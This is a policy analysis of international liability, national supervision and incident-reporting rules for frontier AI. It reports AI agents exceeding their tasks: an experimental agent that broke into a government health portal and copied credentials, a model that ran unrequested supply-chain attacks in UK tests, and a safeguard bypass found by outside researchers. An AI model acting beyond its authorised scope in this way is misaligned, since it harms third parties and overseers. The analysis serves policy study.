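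Tran considers whether governments could build a global compensation system for AI by combining strict liability, channelling, shared compensation funds and agreements between states to share risks. Tran does not propose a specific institution, because agreement between governments seems too difficult.

One of Tran's models is the group of schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF created for people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. Victims could receive money without proving fault, even in countries with weak courts or at war. This would suit the injured hospital patients well, because they could apply to a fund instead of suing a foreign laboratory. Another model is the International Monetary Fund, which coordinates governments' responses to financial crises. It is more relevant to an emergency in which AI agents disrupt banks or power grids in many countries at once.

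The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among the supporters of the nuclear model. In November 2025 he called on governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance, according to the Financial Times.

### What would count as a launch?

A rocket launch happens at a known time and place. An AI treaty would need an equally clear event to make a state liable, but Tran expects governments to disagree about what counts as an "AI incident".

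Public release is the easiest event to observe, but it comes too late to cover internal models such as those in the Medicare incident and the hospital case. Liability that began with training would cover these cases, but also thousands of experiments that never touch an outside computer. It would be better for liability to begin when a system first acts on a computer outside its operators' control. The treaty would then cover accidental connections but not harmless laboratory work.

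The place is harder to define, because a company in California may run an agent on rented servers in Norway for a customer in Brazil. If the treaty copied the Liability Convention and included every state that provides territory or a facility, Norway could have to pay full compensation for damage caused by an agent it knew nothing about. It could try to recover the money from the United States, since the convention lets a state that has paid claim a share from the other states in a joint launch. But a country that only hosts data centres would have good reason to refuse to join, or to insist that only the developer's home state be liable.

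Governments would also have to decide which losses count. Injured patients clearly fit the Liability Convention's definition of damage, but the cost of investigating an intrusion fits only if a court accepts an argument like Canada's about Cosmos 954. Australia would have to extend that argument considerably to recover the costs of the Medicare incident, because the agent did not make any property unfit for use. A new treaty could avoid the dispute by listing investigation costs, lost data and interrupted services as damage. The parties to the Paris Convention made a similar change when they added economic loss and the cost of preventive measures to it.

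### Tracing harm to one developer

Canada could identify Cosmos 954 fairly easily. The Soviet Union had reported its launch to the United Nations, one fragment had Cyrillic letters, and Soviet officials admitted where the debris came from. Australia and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had entered their systems until OpenAI told them. A treaty on compensation would therefore do little unless developers also had to keep records and disclose them after an accident.

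Even when it is clear which model caused the damage, several companies may have contributed to it. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives patients false advice, the local company is the more obvious defendant, but the American developer's liability is unsettled.

Channelling would settle this in advance by naming one of them. But the 2006 principles define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the accident happens, and in the hospital case that could be the testing firm. A small firm might go bankrupt before it had paid all the patients. Tran notes that a nuclear operator is a large, well-funded company, whereas a business using someone else's AI model may be a start-up in a poor country. If the treaty named the original developer, victims would have access to more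 money, but the developer might have to pay for harm caused by a customer who had deliberately removed the safeguards.

The choice is simpler for internal models. The laboratory trains the system, decides who may test it and can insist on isolated machines, so it is the natural equivalent of a reactor operator even when it hires another firm to run the test. A first treaty that covered only internal models would avoid many of the disputes about customers and downloaded copies, and it would cover the systems that outsiders find hardest to check.

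None of these designs suits slow, scattered harms. Tran lists cultural erosion and biased decisions among AI's possible cross-border effects, but no claims office could reliably attribute such effects to one developer.

### Could insurers price the risk?

Insurers set a price by estimating how often accidents happen and how much they cost. Tran reports that Lloyd's of London and other insurers have developed cover for losses from AI, including losses caused by false statements from chatbots. In these cases the victim is usually easy to identify and the loss is limited.

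A disaster is much harder to insure, but nuclear reactors once seemed uninsurable too. American companies were reluctant to build them until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a federal guarantee. Insurers have since taken on far more of the risk. The British pool of nuclear insurers increased its capacity from about €200 million in 2004 to €1.2 billion in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear insurers provide 'certainty' to support decarbonisation* (2021). That increase took 20 years of talks with the government and the operators, even though engineers already understood the technology well.

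AI is also difficult to insure because thousands of customers may use copies of the same model, and one flaw could cause losses for all of them within hours. A fault in one reactor does not usually make reactors in other countries fail the same day. An insurer covering many users of the same AI model would have to pay them all at once, so it would probably insist on a low cap, as nuclear insurers did, and leave the largest losses to governments.

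Public money creates moral hazard, because a company may take more risks if someone else will pay for its accidents. Tran adds that the public would bear the losses while the companies kept the profits. Governments could justify supporting vaccine makers during a pandemic because everyone benefited from rapid vaccination, but it is less clear that commercial AI is a public good in the same way. Few scholars want the state to fully underwrite compensation for harm caused by AI, unless it takes a large part in the risky work or benefits directly from it.

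The industry fund in the 2006 principles would reduce this problem. A government could make frontier developers pay a yearly fee into the fund and use public money only when it ran out. A lower fee for isolating test machines would also give laboratories a financial reason to do it. The size of the cap would matter too, because Toby Walsh's complaint that AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them applies equally to a liability cap they could easily pay.

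### Would the home states agree?

A treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States is already a party to two demanding treaties of this kind, the Liability Convention and a nuclear convention under which governments contribute public funds. When the Liability Convention opened for signature in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union were both launching satellites, and a falling object from one could land on the other. By joining, each gave up some freedom and gained protection.

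An AI treaty would be less evenly balanced, because a few home states would pay for most accidents and many other states would mainly receive compensation. American victims of American laboratories might gain nothing if the treaty followed the Liability Convention, which excludes damage to a launching state's own citizens. The United States would benefit mainly when a foreign laboratory's agent caused harm in America. It does not even accept that states have a general duty of due diligence in cyberspace, so it is unlikely to agree to liability without fault.

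Tran thinks that competition between the United States and China makes agreement harder still. Each has an incentive to let other countries bear the costs of accidents if paying them would slow its own companies, and neither can easily check what the other is developing. The nuclear treaties caused similar arguments. Careful countries asked why they should help pay for another country's mismanagement, and China, which has many reactors, joined neither of the main treaty systems.

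The laboratories might want a treaty that capped their liability and replaced lawsuits in dozens of countries with one procedure. That was a large part of the bargain with the nuclear industry. But in the 1950s American companies waited for government support before building reactors. AI laboratories have not waited, so governments have less to offer them in exchange for stricter rules.

Affected states could begin without the great powers, as the mostly European members of the Paris Convention did. They could create a fund that paid their own victims immediately and then tried to recover the money from the developer, so injured patients would no longer have to wait for a foreign court. But while the United States stayed outside the treaty, members would bear any loss they could not recover from an American laboratory.

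## What governments can require of private AI research

A treaty can require a state to prevent dangerous tests, but the state needs a law that authorizes someone to stop them. Supervisory power is the legal authority to set conditions for an activity, inspect it, stop it and punish those who break the rules. A government may have some of these powers without the others. For example, a health inspector who can enter a restaurant's kitchen but cannot close it may be unable to stop the cook from serving bad fish.

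Governments can supervise products more easily than research, because a company has to offer a product to somebody. The hard question for any AI law is therefore who may inspect an internal model that is still in training, or halt the training. In the United States and the European Union, which have most of the relevant law, no official has a general power to do either.

### Voluntary supervision in Washington

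President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make companies report on the training, security and safety test results of very large AI models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Officials could demand information about a training run, but they had no power to stop it.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In a further order that month, he directed officials to remove AI rules that slowed innovation and gave them 180 days to write a new plan, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025). The government still tests models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but under agreements with the companies.

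Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), keeps this approach. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Their developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the models to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model, but it does not prevent Congress from creating one. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

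The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That may deter criminals, but it gives the government no authority over a laboratory whose agent breaks into a computer by accident.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. According to NDTV Profit, Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the promise "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026), but it has no legal force. If a signatory dismissed its auditor, no official could fine it for breaking the Accord. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, might have a case if the company kept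 telling customers that it complied.

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Senator Josh Hawley had opened a separate probe of the Hugging Face attack earlier that month, according to Axios. Such investigators can demand documents and question executives. The FTC can also sue, but neither it nor a senator can order a laboratory to stop training because a model looks dangerous.

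On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton is a Wall Street lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and has no background in technology. His group will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also helps lead it.

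The Force has 120 days, until around the beginning of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and the government's role. Under its charter, as described in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it is to review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and to strengthen the response "under existing authorities". It therefore has influence but no new legal powers, and no new law backs its demand that developers disclose incidents immediately.

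### Why Claude Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Ten days after the White House disclaimed compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department required a licence for two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw.

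On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States, and gave the company less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check every user's nationality at once, so it switched both models off for everyone.

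The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". By the time it restored access, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws, and that CAISI's researchers considered the safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but if it is right about the weaker models, the suspension kept very little from attackers.

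In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports, and Just Security notes that the department has often done this with chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, the department's letter to Anthropic relied on a provision about emerging and foundational technologies.

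It is doubtful whether the provision fits. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. A user receives the model's answers, but the letter required a licence for the models themselves. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* adds the practical objection that officials can trace a chip by its serial number but have no physical point at which to check software.

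The letter still matters for research, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's country. If the Commerce Department's theory is sound, the department could apply it to a model still in training and keep many of a laboratory's researchers away from it. That would badly disrupt the work, but American employees could continue it, and no inspector would gain the right to examine the model. Restricting which nationalities can work on a model would also do little to prevent an agent from escaping during a test.

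Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process, which Congress has not created.

### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The state's attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

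The law covers some work inside the laboratory. Its definition of catastrophic risk, in the text published by Counsel Stack, includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The danger must be large, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over a billion dollars of damage. A laboratory that ignored its own plan during training could therefore face a penalty. But the laboratory writes the plan, and the law does not let officials halt a training run because they think the plan is too weak.

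New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also relies on published plans and reports and requires no licence. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315. All three laws focus on catastrophes, so the Medicare intrusion, which caused no injuries and no damage on that scale, would fall well below their main threshold.

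A $1 million fine is small for a company with $500 million in revenue, and trivial for OpenAI. The laws may work better by giving employees, journalists and prosecutors a written promise they can compare with the company's conduct.

### The campaign against state laws

In American law, preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Senate rejected an attempt to preempt state AI laws in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. Trump tried other means in December 2025, ordering the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

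According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state laws. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

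Political pressure can also stop a state bill without a lawsuit. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to require safety plans and incident reports from large AI developers. The White House told a Republican in the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable". It had passed a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

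Members of Congress have also tried to write preemption into a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Fiefia and 202 other state legislators opposed the suspension. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to leave the federal government in charge of national and international risks and the states in charge of how AI is used in fields they already oversee. This division would suit frontier research well, since a runaway agent does not stay in one state, but only if the federal government used its authority.

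### A bill that would reach training

The FRONTIER Act would give a federal official the power to stop an internal model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed it before House committees in September. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
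- A large developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. It must register, follow a published safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its handling of catastrophic risk.

The assessors would cover internal use as well as released models. The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would give them access on request to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer would choose and pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient, but the government could withhold the assessor's licence and order extra assessments.

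A large developer would have to file a statement to develop a frontier model lawfully, but the statement lists only its names, offices, main owners and contacts. Registration would not be a licensing system for training, because a company that filed the statement and paid the fee could train whatever it liked until somebody found an imminent catastrophic risk.

Section 8 would then let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding, with new evidence for each renewal. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring the order could cost the developer up to $10 million a day. No other federal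 official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so a repeat of the Fable letter would need some other justification.

The threshold for a catastrophe is again high, at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. If a laboratory saw its agent escape from a test and copy files from one hospital, it might have to report a loss of control, but the Secretary could suspend the work only after finding that a catastrophe on that scale was imminent.

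Governments also need enough staff to enforce these requirements. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* lists the tasks the bill gives a new under secretary, including writing rules, reviewing incident reports and licensing the assessors. The under secretary would have 180 days to set up the rules and reporting channels. An office without enough engineers would rely on the opinion of assessors who are paid by the laboratories.

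As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new safety disclosure, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. On 19 November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her new version would also require audits of AI systems that help build their successors, research that laboratories do almost entirely in private.

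Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate in Washington on 1 December. Neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director, Alan Butler, expected a comprehensive law within a year, and the industry representative, Matt Schruers, doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

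### The research exclusion in Europe

The European Union has the strongest powers over models on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

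These requirements apply only if the model reaches the European market. Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. A separate exclusion covers systems and models made solely for scientific research.

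The consequences differ for three kinds of internal model.

The Act partly covers a model being trained for later sale. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run, and the provider of a systemic-risk model must consider dangers arising from its development. Once the model is on sale, the Commission can therefore ask how the company managed those dangers. It has much less basis for intervening during training, and it cannot withdraw a model from the market before the model is on sale.

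The clearest gap in the Act's coverage is experimental models that a laboratory never intends to release. The laboratory can train, test and discard such a model without becoming its provider under the Act.

The Act is less clear about models that employees use in their daily work. Under the Act's preamble, a company may count as having put its own model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If a laboratory uses an unreleased model to write the code for its next chatbot, it is debatable whether that use is "essential", and the laboratory would naturally argue that it is not.

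The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other laws, such as those on hacking and personal data, still apply. If OpenAI's experimental model had entered a health portal in Ireland instead of Australia, a lawyer could argue that an agent on the live internet was no longer in a laboratory test. OpenAI would reply that the Act uses "real-world testing" to mean planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and that the intrusion was unplanned. OpenAI's reading seems closer to the text. Irish police could investigate the intrusion, but the Commission would have difficulty using the AI Act to halt the research.

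### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with their developers, and Anthropic says the institute helped test Fable's safeguards before release. The institute's experts can find a dangerous ability, but ministers have no AI law under which to order a laboratory to stop.

China regulates AI services offered to the public more closely. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion. But the rules exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, an exception much like the European one. What would happen in practice may differ from the written rules, since the Chinese government has many other ways to pressure a company.

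| Jurisdiction | Who may inspect an internal model in training? | Who may halt it? | Highest penalty under the AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | CAISI, if the developer agrees; investigators can demand documents | Nobody has a general power; Commerce has used export controls to cut off foreign staff | None specific to AI research |
| California and New York | Nobody routinely | Nobody, on grounds of danger alone | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
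| European Union | The Commission, but in practice after the model reaches the market | Nobody, if the model stays off the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute, if the developer agrees | Nobody under an AI law | None |
| China | Nobody under the 2023 rules | Nobody under the 2023 rules | None for unreleased research |
| FRONTIER Act (bill as introduced) | Licensed assessors, at very large developers | The Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk | $10 million a day for violating an emergency order |

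### Should a training run need a licence?

Most of these rules allow research until somebody finds a reason to intervene. A licensing law would make it illegal to start a large training run without an official's approval.

Sam Altman supported a version of this in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke the licence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two proposals that go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a pause in advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, and Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban models that can design better successors until Congress has put safeguards in place. A milder Senate bill of 2025, in the text on Congress.wiki,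 let developers train an advanced system but barred them from deploying it until they met certain duties to the government, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

The best argument for licensing is that later controls may come too late. An internal agent can do harm on its first day of testing, and a recall cannot recover a finished model that has been stolen. Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who knows most about the system. Inspecting laboratories before they begin work would make it easier for a home state to show other states that it had taken reasonable care, and much harder for its government to claim ignorance if something went wrong.

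Opponents' first objection is cost. Schruers argues that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and his trade association, the CCIA, claims that replacing state AI laws with federal law would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The figure also covers state rules in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of licensing a few enormous training runs. A developer that spends billions on computers can afford an inspection, although a delay of several months might cost it far more than the inspectors' fee.

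Regulatory capture is a more serious worry, because established laboratories could help write requirements that only they can meet. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times in 2023 that leading companies wanted to control their own regulation under the guise of safety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued the same year that licensing would concentrate the industry and would fail anyway, because training costs keep falling and more people will be able to build capable models. A high licensing threshold exempts small companies only until they grow past it, and a government that lowers the threshold as costs fall will have to license many more people.

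LeCun also objected to any regulation of research and development. Nobody knows beforehand which experiments will be useful, and an official who must approve each one is likely to refuse unfamiliar ones. Officials who wanted to make an example of a critic, as a judge found they did in Anthropic's dispute with the defence department, could also refuse the company a licence. Licensing would therefore need written criteria, short deadlines and an appeal to an independent court, which are roughly what Anthropic asked for after the Fable letter.

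The Trump administration's main argument is about competition between countries. Clayton says that "the risk of not being first is high", especially because of America's adversaries, and he rejects a pause. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports his view that existing consumer and product-liability laws can deal with AI's harms. Those laws mostly work after an injury. The argument about rivals is stronger against a long American pause than against a licence that takes a few weeks, but its strength depends on how quickly China would take advantage of the delay, which nobody can measure well. There is also nothing in it for Australia, which bears some of the risk of American research whether or not America comes first.

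The difficulty of predicting what a model can do may matter more than any of these. Even the developers cannot be sure before they run it, so an official who reads the plans for a training run cannot know whether the resulting model will be able to break into a power station's computers. A sensible licence would therefore have to set conditions for the work, such as isolated test machines, monitoring, and pauses for new tests at fixed stages of training.

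The incidents of 2026 are a stronger argument for such conditions than for requiring a license to train. OpenAI's agent reached the Medicare portal because it had a live connection and nobody was watching closely enough, and a smaller model with the same tools might have done so too. A rule that agents may not access outside computers until an inspector has checked the controls would address that failure, and researchers could still train what they like on a machine with no outside connection. The argument for licensing training is based on a different fear, that a future model will be dangerous even behind those controls, in which case checking the network connection would not be enough.

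## How governments learn what a laboratory has built

An inspector can check a laboratory's test machine only if somebody has told the government that the machine exists. Other states cannot fairly blame a government for ignoring a danger it had no means of discovering. But the duty to prevent harm also covers dangers a government should have known about, so it may still be at fault if its officials choose not to look. For example, if state A closed the inbox of its AI safety office because the reports had become awkward, a court would be unlikely to excuse its ignorance.

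Governments get most of their information about internal models from developers, through scheduled reports, incident reports and tests the developers have agreed to. They get less from employees, victims, chip sellers and spies, but a laboratory has less control over these sources.

### Routine risk reports

Some laws require developers to report on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes the same duty, but New York's office must agree to any other schedule.

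These summaries can cover models that nobody outside the company has seen, but officials receive the developer's conclusions without the tests behind them, and only about dangers on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Developers need not mention an agent that can break into a poorly protected statistics website. Both states also exempt the summaries from public records laws, so independent researchers cannot check them.

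Developers must publish a separate report when they deploy a new model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. A laboratory that gave an unreleased agent to a testing firm, as in the hospital case, would not have to publish anything about it.

The European Union asks for some information earlier. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, also agree to provide a detailed safety report when the model goes on the market. An experimental model that its developer never intends to sell probably falls outside both requirements.

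### What counts as an incident

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or alters or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
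4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York it will have 72 hours, starting when it either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which means it cannot gain time by delaying its formal finding. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states allow 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

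The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is broader. It includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The code of practice gives its signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, fixed deadlines that run from when they learn of their model's involvement:

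- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure,
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach,
- ten days for a death, and
- fifteen days for the other kinds of serious harm.

### The deadlines applied to the Medicare intrusion

According to the documents that Information Age summarises, the agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, just under 83 days before OpenAI's email of 10 September. The usual dates give 84 days because they combine the American date of the intrusion, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. An earlier Information Age article dates OpenAI's discovery to around 11 August, about 54 days after the intrusion and 30 days before the email.

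The table starts every clock on 11 August and, for the moment, ignores whether each rule would have applied.

| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date for notice | Days after the intrusion | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 12 August | 55 | 29 |
| New York, other incidents | 72 hours | 14 August | 57 | 27 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 16 August | 59 | 25 |
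| California, other incidents | 15 days | 26 August | 69 | 15 |
| What OpenAI did | No deadline | 10 September | 84 | 0 |

Under any of the deadlines, the news would have come at least two weeks earlier, but it could not have come before 11 August. Almost two-thirds of the delay passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report.

Frequent searches of agents' records can help victims far more than a strict reporting deadline. If a laboratory searches its records every week and then takes the full 15 days to report, the victim hears within 22 days. If another laboratory reports within 24 hours but takes 54 days to discover the intrusion, as OpenAI did, the victim hears on day 55. OpenAI found the intrusion during a review prompted by the attack on Hugging Face, not through a routine search. Without that attack, the Australian government might still not know about the intrusion.

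A fast report may also be wrong, but waiting does not guarantee accuracy. OpenAI took 30 days over its email, in which it said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Its public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). California and New York sensibly let developers amend a report.

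Almost 36 more hours passed before Services Australia's security team noticed the email in a "daily sweep" of its inbox for public tip-offs. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the email nine days after OpenAI sent it. A reporting law should therefore name an office that has staff on duty at all hours and can work out who else needs to know.

### Would anyone have had to report it?

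California's law was already in force in June 2026, but the intrusion does not fit any of its four categories. The agent entered a government server, and nobody accessed OpenAI's model weights. The damage was far from catastrophic. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent for a while, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. In the published accounts, the agent got around the website's defences, but nothing suggests that it deceived OpenAI. The intrusion would not have been covered by New York's law either, even if that law had been in force and the model had some connection with the state. This is consistent with what OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament, which was that they could choose whether to notify anyone.

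If the portal had been in Ireland, the EU code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches would come closest to covering the incident. Lawyers could dispute whether copying aggregate statistics and credentials was "serious". OpenAI's better defence would be that it never intended to release the model, since the AI Act excludes research before a model reaches the market. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, so a company may report an incident without waiting for answers to such legal questions.

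Even when an incident must be reported, the government of the country where it happened might not be told. Californian officials may pass a report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may choose to send reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. In the EU, reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to authorities in the member states. If a Californian laboratory's AI agent killed a patient in Sydney, the laboratory could meet its 15-day deadline by reporting only to California, and the Australian government might not be informed.

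Australia plans to require rapid notice, which would close this gap for Australians, but Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has not yet decided which companies and models the requirement will cover.

A simpler reporting trigger would suit cases like this one better. Developers could be required to report whenever their agent enters an outside computer without permission, whatever the damage, and to notify both the authorities and the computer's owner. OpenAI's experience suggests that a regulator with a modest staff could read all the reports, including trivial ones. The company's review covered "billions" of runs and led it to notify "dozens of third parties".

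### Testing by AI security institutes

An AI security institute learns about a model by using it. The developer usually offers access shortly before release, and the institute's staff measure the model's abilities, such as hacking, and try to defeat its safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute has had better access than an ordinary customer. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the filters that block hacking requests switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

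This is similar to what went wrong in Australia, where an agent with an innocent task took steps that nobody had authorised. Because the institute published its findings on 28 September, the United States could hardly argue that it had no warning of such behaviour, even though the institute is British.

Testing can also miss weaknesses. The British institute's tests missed a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon's researchers later found. Test results go out of date quickly too. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the institute estimated that the length of task a model can usually complete was doubling about every four months.

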